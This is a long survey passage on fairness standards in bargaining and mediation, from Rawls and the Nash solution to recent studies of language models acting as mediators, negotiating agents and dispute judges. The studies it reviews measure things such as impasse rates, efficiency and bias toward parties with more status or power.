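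In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objected to the whole approach, since Matthew gets more evenings only because he prefers noise to silence. If their tastes were reversed, Luke would get more. To make the problem more obvious, Rawls changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his sonatas at the same time. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, and on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to play whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness".

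Rawls thought people should agree in advance on principles for judging disputes, without knowing how those principles will affect them. He considered it a mistake to start from a particular dispute and take everyone's preferences and positions as given. He did not object to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how rational egoists might behave.

It is unclear how far this applies to mediation. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate bargaining advantages that build up over time. But that passage concerns principles for a society's basic institutions, so someone could accept it and still think that two companies negotiating a contract under fair laws may use whatever bargaining power they have.

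Still, laws and other rules often determine the fallback. If Luke and Matthew's leases banned music unless both neighbors consented, failure to agree would mean silence instead of noise. Equal gains would then give Luke about 22 of the 43 evenings and Matthew 21, although neither man's tastes had changed. Barry's *Theories of Justice* begins with the same two neighbors and considers other starting points, as well as solutions that do not depend on a starting point.

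### Would a deal that ignores power hold?

Defenders of fallback-based rules can answer Rawls on practical grounds, arguing that the stronger party will refuse or later abandon a proposal that ignores fallbacks.

Party 1 can reasonably refuse anything below its fallback of 160, but it doesn't have to refuse 200, which the largest-total rule gives it without considering fallbacks. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that every outcome better for both parties than their fallbacks seems rationally acceptable. In its example, two soldiers would each get 1 point without an agreement and could get 2 each with one. If one of them can make a single take-it-or-leave-it claim, he does best to claim 2.99999 and leave the other 1.00001. The soldiers have equal fallbacks, so the entire difference comes from control of the process.

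A party may also refuse a proposal because it expects to do better by continuing to bargain. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, cite a well-known result that rational negotiators who take turns making offers will approach the Nash solution as they lose less from delay. Party 1 might therefore hold out for 220. In experiments without mediators, strong negotiators who knew their advantage also tended to think a fair deal should reflect it, so some may reject 200 as unfair. These are predictions about particular people in a particular process, and a mediator can test them by making the proposal.

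Whether a deal lasts depends partly on who enforces it. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) argues that fairness evolved to help people choose among arrangements that were already stable. In his account, fairness norms that work balance power but can't replace it. Without outside enforcement, he expects people to settle on gains in proportion to weights set by their culture, so the gains are equal only when the weights are. With outside enforcement, his analysis leads to the agreement with the largest total gains, after each person's gains are weighted in a similar way.

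Binmore discusses everyday coordination, such as who goes through a door first, so his argument should be applied to formal mediation with care. It suggests the claim about durability is stronger for a ceasefire or parenting arrangement that depends on continued cooperation than for a settlement that a court will enforce. His weights also call for caution, because if a culture gives high-status people larger weights, equal treatment by local standards will favor them.

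Even without enforcement, durability doesn't always favor the stronger party. At 200 points each, Party 1 would leave if its fallback rose by more than 40 points, and Party 2 would leave if its fallback rose by more than 160. Under equal gains, the threshold is 80 for both. If Party 2 later found an alternative worth 130, it would abandon the equal-gains deal, which gives it 120, but keep the Nash deal, which gives it 160. A mediator concerned about durability therefore has to consider whose alternatives are likely to improve.

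### When the fallback was unfairly obtained

Some people who base morality on bargaining also deny that every fallback is an acceptable starting point. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) excludes from the fallback any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. He argues that cooperation without this condition tends to be unstable and to rely on ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. If so, durability is a reason to reject fallbacks obtained through harm.

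Suppose both parties originally had fallbacks of 100 points. Party 1 then illegally took some of Party 2's customers, which raised its own fallback to 160 and lowered Party 2's to 40. A mediator who applied the equal-gains rule to the current fallbacks would give 240 points to Party 1 and 120 to Party 2, so Party 1 would profit again from taking the customers. With the original fallbacks, all four rules would give each party 200. Party 1 should still accept, because 200 is more than the 160 it would get without an agreement.

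In this case the mediator uses the current fallbacks to determine which deals are possible and the corrected ones to decide which of those to recommend. But if the illegal gains had raised Party 1's fallback to 210, Party 1 would refuse 200, and only a court or other authority could take the advantage away. Correcting the fallbacks also requires the mediator to decide that Party 1 acted wrongly, which is normally a judge's job. The mediator could avoid this by relying only on facts that the parties accept or a court has already found, though a weak party may be unable to prove what happened.

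People also disagree about the right starting point. Gauthier derives his from John Locke's idea that people who take resources must leave enough for others. Koons (1994) criticizes that choice and argues that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem. If so, several starting points might work as long as everyone expected to use the same one, and a mediator would have reason to get the parties to agree on one before discussing terms.

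### How a rule gets into software

Programmers can give a mediator an explicit objective, which the parties can see and object to. AutoMed, for example, favors the deal with the highest combined ranking, which is close to the largest-total rule. A trade association could have its members choose a rule before any dispute arose, when none of them knew which side they would be on. That would be closer to what Rawls asked for than choosing a rule after one party had gained the advantage.

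A formula may not work as intended, because its result depends on the numbers the mediator puts into it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose the same agreement when the units change, but Gupta and colleagues point out that other distortions can change their results. In their example of two parties choosing a number between 0 and 1, both rules pick 0.5. Squaring Party 1's dissatisfaction scores preserves its order of preference but makes it look less dissatisfied with middling outcomes. The Nash solution then moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62, both closer to what Party 2 wants.

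Gupta and colleagues warn that such distortions can arise by accident when software estimates numerical preferences from people's choices between options. They also prove that a mediator given only the direction each party prefers can't find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every case. To apply either rule reliably, a mediator also needs information about how strong each party's preferences are.

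A system trained on human text or past deals may have no stated objective, but its proposals still fall somewhere on or below the frontier. It might learn the custom of equal splits, or reproduce the shares that stronger parties got in the past. Singh and colleagues studied whether models that learned directly from recorded deals would reproduce those shares, then tried to correct what the models had learned.

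Their system describes each party with three numbers: its fallback, its budget and a weight for its priorities. A neural network combines these into a summary of the negotiation. A diffusion model, a type of model better known for generating images, then starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until it has a score for each party. During the last steps, a correction pushes the scores toward the Nash solution. In simplified form, it tries to minimize:

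−α × (sum of the logarithms of the gains) + β × (shortfalls below the fallbacks) + γ × (overshoot beyond the frontier)

The numbers α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so reducing the first part raises the product that defines the Nash solution. The second part discourages scores that a party would refuse, and the third discourages scores too high to be possible. The system doesn't need the exact frontier of each negotiation, but it assumes that all possible scores lie within a circle of fixed radius.

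Singh and colleagues tested the system on 25,000 artificial negotiations and two datasets of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and in Deal or No Deal they divide books, hats and balls. The results below are the average product of the parties' gains, as a percentage of the highest possible product.

| Method | Artificial negotiations | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
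|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting scores directly from past deals | 40.1% | 0.03% | 61.8% |
| Diffusion model without the correction | 24.3% | 5.6% | 67.5% |
| Correction at every step | 59.3% | 45.7% | 88.1% |
| Correction only in the last steps | 99.5% | 54.2% | 88.7% |

With the correction in the last steps, no proposal gave either party less than its fallback, compared with about 6 percent of proposals for the artificial negotiations without it. A single adjustment after the model had finished barely raised the score on CaSiNo, to 5.9 percent. Correcting from the first step interfered with what the model had learned about which scores were possible.

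Singh and colleagues blame the poor results without the correction on human habits, such as settling early and claiming too little. That is plausible, but they don't report how the human deals scored, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from the people rather than from the models or the way the data were scaled. They also chose the correction's settings by comparing results on the test cases, so the reported figures are probably higher than the system would achieve on new cases.

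The system is still some way from being a working mediator. It assumes that each party's fallbacks and priorities are known, so it doesn't account for bluffing. It also produces scores instead of terms, so someone would have to find a deal worth those scores to both parties. Singh and colleagues suggest rerunning cases with equal fallbacks to measure how much unequal fallbacks affect the outcome, but they report no such results.

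They describe the system's proposals as equitable, which is true only if the Nash solution is the right standard. If the system works perfectly, it gives the stronger party exactly the advantage that this standard allows. Its score doesn't show which party is worse off when it falls short. In the two-issue example, the highest possible product is 7,200. The deal at 200 points each and the deal at 240 and 120 both have a product of 6,400 (40 × 160 and 80 × 80). Both therefore score 89 percent, about the same as the system's result on Deal or No Deal, but Party 2 gets 80 more points in the first deal.

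## Language models as mediators in disputes

Singh and colleagues' system takes numbers as input and returns numbers, but people in a dispute rarely give numbers. They accuse, explain and make demands, and a mediator has to find a possible trade in what they write. Language models can read and answer such messages, so one system could in principle handle both the conversation and the search for a deal. Researchers first studied whether the models' messages looked like good mediation, and have only recently tested whether the messages change the deals people make.

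### Judging the messages

For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, over matters such as noise and undelivered parcels. GPT-4o and human annotators each chose a type of intervention, such as calming the discussion or proposing a solution, and wrote a message. Evaluators who didn't know which responses were the model's rated its choice of intervention as equal to or better than the human's in 62 percent of cases, and its message in 84 percent. The 62 percent includes nine ties; evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19. The annotators were co-authors of the study without mediation experience, and no disputants replied to the messages.

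Hale, Kim and colleagues came closer to a live test in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026). In their role-play, a buyer expects a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and receives a generic one. The seller says the listing never promised a Bryant jersey, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded conversations between people playing these roles and rated the need for a mediator after each exchange. On its ten-point scale, disputes that ended in impasse averaged 5.5 and resolved disputes averaged 3.2. When 106 people compared one of the model's messages with one by an untrained human, 71 preferred the model's.

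The same researchers then had untrained people mediate 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81 percent of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77 percent of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference well within chance. Afterwards, GPT-4o read the conversations and marked where it would have stepped in. Among the mediators whose timing was closest to the model's, 11 percent of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29 percent among the rest. The relationship between timing and impasse was not statistically significant, but mediators who intervened for the same reasons as the model had significantly fewer impasses.

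Similarity to the model may partly be a sign of an easy dispute. In a calm dispute there is little reason for a person or a model to intervene, so their timing matches and the parties settle anyway. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the model would have been a good mediator. Hale and colleagues accept that only a study with a model placed directly between two people could determine how well it mediates.

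### A live trial with human sellers

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation with a person on only one side of the dispute. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller in the jersey dispute, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had another online participant as mediator and 59 had no mediator. The parties had to settle the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues and could earn a bonus for doing well on the ones that mattered most to them. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

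After each message, the AI mediator used GPT-5 mini to rate the need to intervene. If the score was above seven out of ten, the larger GPT-5 wrote the intervention. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions. Both the human and AI mediators could see how the buyer and the seller had distributed their points.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
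| Disputes ending in impasse | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | – |

The impasse rates do not differ significantly (p = .53), so the trial gives no firm evidence that the AI mediator prevented impasses, but it was too small to rule out an effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need more than 300 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 47 and 58 percent.

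AI and human mediators differ much more clearly in how often they suggest trades, although a language model counted the suggestions. In one dispute, the AI mediator offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a brief apology, and the seller would remove or update the review that day and give a 20 percent store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and both would post neutral updates. A human mediator in the same position told the parties only that both would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch observe that the AI is an evaluative mediator because it tends to suggest solutions, although its instructions were only to guide the parties neutrally toward a voluntary agreement.

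Sellers also sounded less upset after the AI mediator spoke. GPT-4.1 rated the anger, fear and sadness in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.24 just before an intervention to 0.18 just after it. The scores did not change significantly after human mediators' messages, or with time alone in unmediated disputes, measured at the points where GPT-5 mini would have intervened. Human raters agreed moderately with GPT-4.1 about anger (a correlation of .58) but hardly at all about fear or sadness, so the result is best read as a drop in anger.

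Less anger may help the parties think about trades, but it isn't always good for the person who was angry. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely. A seller who stops sounding angry may have seen a way to resolve the dispute or given up on a fair complaint, and an emotion score is the same in both cases.

### How much there was to gain

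A mediator can find only the trades that the parties' priorities allow. To measure this, Hale and Gratch calculated each dispute's integrative potential (IP) from the points that the buyer (B) and the seller (S) gave to each issue:

IP = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| × |S|)

B · S means multiplying the two parties' points on each issue and adding up the results. |B| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points, and |S| is the same for the seller. The formula gives 0 if both parties distribute their points the same way and 1 if no issue matters to both of them.

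The AI buyer always had the same priorities, which came from the averages in earlier disputes between people. The sellers' priorities varied, with these averages:

| Issue | Buyer's points | Sellers' average points |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

For a seller with exactly these average priorities, the calculation is:

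- B · S = 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1 = 3,089
- |B| × |S| = 62.2 × 53.9 = 3,353
- IP = 1 − 3,089/3,353, or about 0.08

This is low because both sides care most about the refund. The two-issue example, in which the parties have opposite priorities, scores 0.2. A seller who gave 70 points to the buyer's review and 10 to everything else would raise the jersey dispute to 0.59. High-potential disputes therefore involved sellers whose priorities were fairly far from the average.

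The AI mediator had an advantage over the human ones in those disputes. The higher the integrative potential, the more points sellers earned with the AI mediator relative to a human mediator (p = .04). This relationship was not significant for buyers' points (p = .16) and was marginal for joint points (p = .056). The estimated effects for sellers and buyers were fairly similar, at 0.39 and 0.27 on a standardized scale, and a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance, so these results don't show that the AI mediator favored sellers.

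The evidence on joint gains is weaker than readers might expect from the number of trade suggestions. An impasse counted as zero points for both sides, so a mediator could raise the average just by preventing walkaways, without finding better trades. The analysis also compared the AI mediator only with the human ones. Human-mediated disputes had the highest impasse rate of the three groups, so doing better than those mediators doesn't show that the AI did better than no mediator.

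Joint points also conceal how the parties divided the gains. Three possible deals, scored with the average priorities and leaving apologies aside, make this plain:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up | 43 | 35 | 78 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review comes down | 57 | 46 | 103 |
| Full refund, both reviews come down | 73 | 30 | 103 |

The second deal is a good integrative trade, because both parties do better than with a partial refund. The third has a slightly higher total before rounding (103.3 against 103.0), so a mediator that maximized joint points would choose it, leaving the seller worse off than with the partial refund. In a trial that reports only joint points, the two deals would look equally successful. Integrative potential is also an imperfect guide to how much a trade is worth, since in this example a dispute with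 a potential of only 0.08 still has a trade that raises the total by a third.

Neither side in this trial had the advantage of a better fallback, since both lost their bonus if anyone walked away. The trial therefore did not test how the AI mediator would treat a seller with a better fallback. Researchers could test this by running Wong's job negotiation, which has unequal fallbacks, with and without a language-model mediator. *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, a registered study, addresses one kind of disadvantage by testing whether outcomes change when people's gender is visible, but its mediator follows predetermined rules instead of conversing.

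The AI buyer also limits the findings. Hale and Gratch used one to create enough conflict to mediate. More than half of the unmediated disputes failed, compared with about a fifth in earlier research where people played both roles. A language model playing the buyer may also accept another model's proposals more readily than an annoyed customer would. The human mediators were novices, and trained professionals might have suggested trades far more often. But GPT-5 is also well behind the best models now available.

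The mediators could see both parties' points, which was perhaps the most important help they had. In practice, a mediator must first learn the parties' priorities, perhaps through private preparation of the kind Bergen and Kraus tested, and it may get them wrong. The priorities can also change. When sellers divided their points again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at only .58.

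### Simulated parties

Replacing the people with language models lets researchers run thousands of disputes and vary how the parties behave. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted six teaching cases from Harvard's negotiation program, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer bargain over a new medicine. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. Some runs had no mediator, and in others GPT-4.1 mediated with either a simple prompt or a more elaborate procedure. In the elaborate procedure, GPT-4.1 looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, then compared three possible responses before speaking.

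GPT-4.1 also scored how much the parties agreed on each topic as the conversation went on. The table shows the average rise in this consensus score, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
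| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The elaborate mediator made a difference of close to four points with both accommodating and competing parties, which is a far larger proportional improvement for those who competed. With parties who avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than having no mediator. The researchers suggest that good mediation can temporarily lower consensus by bringing hidden disagreements into the open. That is a reasonable explanation when someone raises a subject that everyone else has been avoiding, but it could also excuse almost any failure unless the later agreement turns out better.

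A consensus score can't settle the matter because it doesn't measure what a deal is worth. It includes the parties' tone and willingness to compromise, so two polite parties who split every issue in half would score well while missing every trade. The scoring also may not track agreement accurately. Human annotators usually agreed with it about which of two conversation excerpts showed more consensus. But *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with expert ratings of its own simulated disputes and found a correlation of only .37. The paper's own method, which rescores a topic only when the parties are discussing it, reached .82.

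SoCRATES is a harder test for a mediator. Language-model agents searched the web for real disputes in eight fields, from healthcare to international relations, and turned them into scenarios. Yun and colleagues kept 40 that had ended in impasse all three times without a mediator. Eight language models then mediated every scenario under 15 conditions, for 4,800 runs. They had to infer the parties' priorities from the conversation, whereas the mediators in the jersey trial could see them.

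The main measure is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes:

consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

If the parties would reach 0.40 on their own and reach 0.60 with a mediator, the gain is 0.20/0.60, or a third. The best mediator, GPT-5.4 mini, achieved about that on average (34.4 percent), and the worst achieved 15.7 percent. Yun and colleagues cite far more encouraging figures from earlier simulations in a single field, with resolution rates of 80 to 90 percent in work that includes *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025).

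The gain varied widely by type of dispute, averaging 41 percent across the eight mediators in commercial transactions and 17 percent in conflicts inside organizations, so a dispute over a jersey may be among the easier tests. Intervening quickly was not enough, since the two models that responded fastest when consensus fell were among the least effective overall.

Some of the sharpest declines came when both parties put their own interests first, which cut the mediators' gains by 19 to 64 percentage points. This is worrying for unequal disputes, because human negotiators who know they are strong tend to press for a larger share in this way. But the gains fell almost as sharply when the parties were accommodating, possibly because a mediator then has less to add. The eight mediators were mostly small or openly available models, and stronger ones might do better. Yun and colleagues acknowledge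 that consensus does not measure whether the parties found the process fair. They also did not vary what each party could fall back on if the talks failed.

### AI agents without a mediator

If AI representatives could find good deals by themselves, a mediator would have little to add. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Chats to Markets* with AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which AI buyers and sellers bargain over goods, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartments. Each contract has a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. The price only divides the surplus between buyer and seller. The agents can increase the surplus only through the other terms, and neither agent knows how much those terms matter to the other.

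The agents ran out of time in only 0.6 to 8.2 percent of tasks, depending on the model, but they evidently made a good number of bad deals. The contracts they agreed on captured an average of 57 to 67 percent of the largest possible joint surplus. The range falls to 29 to 54 percent if failed talks and deals that left one side worse off are counted as zero.

Very few agreements were both efficient and balanced. No model had more than 8.9 percent of its agreements both fall close to the Pareto frontier and pass a fairly lenient test of balance, which on the frontier requires each side to get at least 28 percent of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21 percent of its agreements, but only 8.5 percent of its agreements met both standards. GPT-5.4 came close in only 14.5 percent, but 8.1 percent met both. A mediator could easily improve on one standard without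 improving on the other.

Newer models need much less help with simple trades. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models exchange two resources in markets where each agent held plenty of what the other wanted. When pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents knew only which resource the other side preferred, they achieved 97.7 percent of the possible gains without a mediator. Telling them exactly how much the other side valued each resource reduced this to 90.8 percent. The same information raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72.1 to 85.6 percent.

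GPT-6 Sol did worse with more information because its agents used the information to claim a larger share. They made more counteroffers that raised their own gain while lowering the total. In 30 of the markets, one agent had more opportunity to do this than the other. Exact information raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and cut the other's by 22.5. This resembles Wong's finding about strong negotiators who knew their advantage, although an opportunity to extract more differs from a better fallback.

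More agreement can also come with a less equal division. In a separate game about a single price, Erdogan and colleagues found that exact information raised the agreement rate between Grok 4.7 agents from 80 to 100 percent when they could exchange six messages. But the average score of those agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, on a scale where an equal division scores 1 and a division of 95 to 5 scores 0.19. Most of the surplus went to whichever agent went first. Sellers received 98.7 percent of it when they went first and 17.4 percent when they went second, so a mediator that chooses who makes the first offer may give one party a large advantage.

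Giving exact information to a mediator is one way to use it without letting the parties use it against each other. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in markets where one agent could extract more than the other, with a mediator that sought the largest total gain both agents would accept. With full information about the agents' preferences, the mediator came close to the maximum. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with less detailed information. However, the mediator did not aim to divide the gain evenly.

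## Which side machine judgments lean toward

Erdogan and colleagues' mediator worked from the agents' preferences, so job titles and legal citations couldn't influence it. A mediator that reads people's messages will often encounter these signs of power. Most of the evidence on how machines respond to them is indirect. It comes from studies of people who judge disputes with advice labeled as AI, models that predict verdicts, and models that compare written answers. These studies find a lot of bias, but it doesn't always favor the stronger side.

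### Human judges with "AI" advice

Dianping, a Chinese review site for local businesses, lets its users vote on disputes between consumers and merchants. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) took 100 of these disputes and wrote new versions that each added one of ten signs of power, such as a cited rule, a threat or technical language. For nine of the signs, they wrote one version with the sign in the merchant's statement and another with it in the consumer's. For the tenth, they reversed the order of the statements.

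Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half of them also saw a suggested verdict with reasons, which they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually written the suggestions, using votes and comments from Dianping's users. The experiment therefore tests how people use advice they think comes from AI, not whether a model is biased.

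Without added signs, unaided participants did not significantly favor either side. The table gives the shift toward the merchant after the researchers added a sign. Each effect size is the average shift divided by how much the shift varied between disputes.

| Sign added to a statement | Effect without advice | Effect with "AI" advice | Difference between the two groups' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
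| Citing a rule | 0.24 (p = .025) | 0.52 (p < .001) | p = .60 |
| Linking to an outside source | 0.19 (p = .061) | 0.31 (p = .003) | p = .92 |
| Threatening consequences | 0.46 (p < .001) | 0.21 (p = .047) | p = .01 |
| Offering or asking for compensation | 0.38 (p < .001) | 0.36 (p = .001) | p = .11 |
| Using technical language | 0.24 (p = .021) | 0.13 (p = .22) | p = .51 |
| Adding length | 0.27 (p = .011) | 0.25 (p = .012) | p = .31 |

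Without AI advice, participants moved toward the merchant in response to five of the ten signs. With the advice, technical language no longer had a significant effect, but the effect of rules grew and the effect of links became significant. Li and colleagues conclude that AI advice reduces most of these biases and amplifies a few.

Directly comparing the two groups supports only part of this conclusion. When a statement contained a threat, participants with advice were significantly less favorable to merchants than those without it, but the groups did not differ significantly for any other sign. The "new" bias toward links comes mostly from more consistent ratings. Multiplying the effect sizes by the reported spread gives an average shift of about 0.26 points without advice and 0.30 with it. For rules, the shift rose from 0.28 to 0.46, which may be a real increase, but the study can't confirm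 it.

The links were empty and nobody had verified anything, but one participant found them more trustworthy "given the verification by AI". A mediator that repeats a party's citation in a neutral summary could give it the same unearned credibility.

Merchants also gained when consumers cited rules or made threats. In interviews, participants said that technical terms added detail when a merchant used them but seemed put on when a consumer did. They also said that a merchant's threat sounded official, while a consumer's sounded emotional. A weaker party may therefore gain nothing by copying the stronger party's style. Li and colleagues suggest calling the parties "Subject A" and "Subject B", but the facts of a complaint about a bakery, for example, would still reveal which party was the merchant.

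Not all of these responses are unfair. In one example, the bakery added that it had given free snacks to customers who couldn't get in, which is relevant if true. Because there were ten signs to test, a stricter threshold of .005 would be reasonable, and among unaided participants only threats and compensation meet it. Meituan, Dianping's parent company, funded the study and employs some of its authors.

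Participants moved toward consumers when the advice criticized the opposing side's case, but not significantly when it only gave reasons for supporting the favored side. An AI adviser could therefore influence a human mediator through the reasons it chooses, even if its recommendation stayed the same.

### Models that backed buyers and trademark owners

Models judging on their own have sometimes leaned toward consumers. In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 disputes from an online marketplace where 17 volunteers vote on each case. Sellers won 62.6 percent of them. Language models judging the same disputes were much less accurate in cases that sellers had won.

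The lean is clearest in cases where the volunteers split nine to eight. DeepSeek-V3 was 66.5 percentage points more accurate when the buyer had won by one vote than when the seller had, so it chose the buyer about 83 percent of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. Always choosing the seller would have matched the volunteers in 62.7 percent of the test cases, a higher share than 12 of the 14 individual models achieved.

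It isn't clear that buyers were the weaker party. Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers win more often because they are professional merchants who know how the platform works. But their instructions to the models describe a second-hand marketplace, where a seller may be someone selling an old phone. The volunteers' votes are also an imperfect standard. If volunteers favor sellers, as Li and colleagues' participants favored merchants, some of the models' apparent errors could be fairer than the votes.

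The models may also have backed buyers because they didn't know the marketplace's norms. The basic instructions were only to choose which side to support. When Sun and colleagues added rules, for example that some wear is normal in second-hand goods, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 54 to 59 percent. Their full system also examined the evidence in stages, consulted past verdicts and simulated a discussion among 17 jurors. It reached 73 percent, and its accuracy differed much less between buyers' and sellers' cases.

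Rules can also introduce bias, however. One added rule favors rejecting a return when the buyer did not read the listing carefully, even if the listing lacked detail. A mediator that learned such rules from a platform would agree with the platform's past verdicts more often, but it would also reproduce any advantage the platform gives sellers.

In disputes over internet domain names, models leaned toward the trademark owner, who probably has more resources than the other party. The trademark owner files a complaint against someone who has registered a similar web address, and a panel decides who keeps it. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *DRAssist*, gave three small models 351 such disputes, two-thirds of which the trademark owner had won. A Mistral model picked the trademark owner in all but two disputes. The other models had the same bias to a lesser degree, but even the best setup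 recognized only 31 percent of the cases the registrant had won.

Mistral's accuracy was 67 percent, the same as it would have scored by always choosing the trademark owner. The lean may come from the public record. Of 3,681 English-language disputes decided in 2021, only 351 had a formal reply from the person who registered the address, and those who don't reply usually lose. A model trained on published decisions could have learned that trademark owners nearly always win, and then applied this to people who did defend themselves.

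Many trademark owners are companies with lawyers, but Pawar and colleagues did not record either side's resources. They use "stronger party" to mean the party more likely to win. Their other dataset, 104 disputes between Indian vehicle owners and insurance companies, has a clearer imbalance. The vehicle owners won 66 percent of these disputes. After the three models rated each argument, their majority vote predicted the winner correctly in 80 percent of the disputes. Pawar and colleagues report no lean toward the insurers.

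A model can also take sides when it is instructed to mediate. In *LLMediator*, Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) had GPT-4 draft messages in a dispute over a camera that broke in the mail. Its instructions were to remain neutral and to ask both parties about the camera's model, value and condition. GPT-4 asked, but first told the seller that part of the responsibility lay in packaging the camera safely. Westermann and colleagues point out that this could count as giving an opinion against the seller. The example shows that an instruction to be neutral can fail, but the parties were two individuals with no obvious difference in power, so it doesn't show whether such failures tend to favor the stronger party.

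### Authority, confidence and length

Studies that change one cue at a time can separate the effect of a party's status from the merits of its case. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects*, researchers had AI agents of different status argue with each other, starting from the same arguments.

The 2026 study found that with one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, persuaders succeeded 25.0 percent of the time when they had lower status and 30.9 percent when they had higher status. The effect persisted in larger models, including GPT-5, but was smaller.

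Labels can also sway a model's judgment. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested two models that choose the better of two written answers, a common way to evaluate AI systems. It swapped labels between the answers, so a change in the choice could not be due to quality. Both models preferred answers labeled as human to those labeled as being of unknown origin, and GPT-4o responded most strongly to the label "Expert".

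*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models deferred far more to claims presented as expert than to a user's own opinion, and deferred more on subjective questions than on those with one right answer. Reasoning step by step usually reduced the deference. Disputes may be especially prone to this problem because questions such as how much someone owes for breaking a promise or disturbing a neighbor rarely have one right answer.

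Citations are a more complicated cue because they may contain real evidence. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four model judges favored answers with more diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, a stronger preference than people showed. The number of citations had mixed effects. These judges could not look up the sources. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that even fake references sway both models and people. A party with a lawyer can easily supply citations, so a mediator that can't check them gives that party an advantage.

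In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas professional judges in the same experiment had responded to sympathy. Prompting GPT-4o to act more like those judges didn't work. In a dispute between a company with a good precedent and a customer with a moving story, GPT-4o's reliance on precedent would help the company. This would be bias only if the precedent didn't apply, since legal authority should sometimes count.

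Wealth is harder to justify as a reason for judging people differently. In simulated criminal cases, *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that the judgments of one small model, LFM 7B, differed significantly between a penniless defendant and one with a million in savings. But the study tested many characteristics of the people involved, so a single result for one model is weak evidence of a general pattern.

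A confident tone may also help a party. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models penalized expressions of uncertainty but people did not. This could hurt a careful party that says it *thinks* the leak began in March when its opponent asserts a date.

The effect of length is less predictable. Model judges often prefer longer answers, but *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found that most of the small models it tested were least likely to be confidently wrong when answers were 90 to 120 words long, and some did worse with longer ones. A preference for length also wouldn't always help the stronger party. In Sun and colleagues' disputes, buyers submitted an average of 5.5 pieces of evidence and sellers 2.5, so a preference for length could have contributed to the models' lean toward buyers, though nobody tested this.

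### Order and dialect

The order in which a model reads two sides' accounts can decide which side wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal questions after reading arguments from both sides. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. Some models consistently favored one position in the order, while others were unstable.

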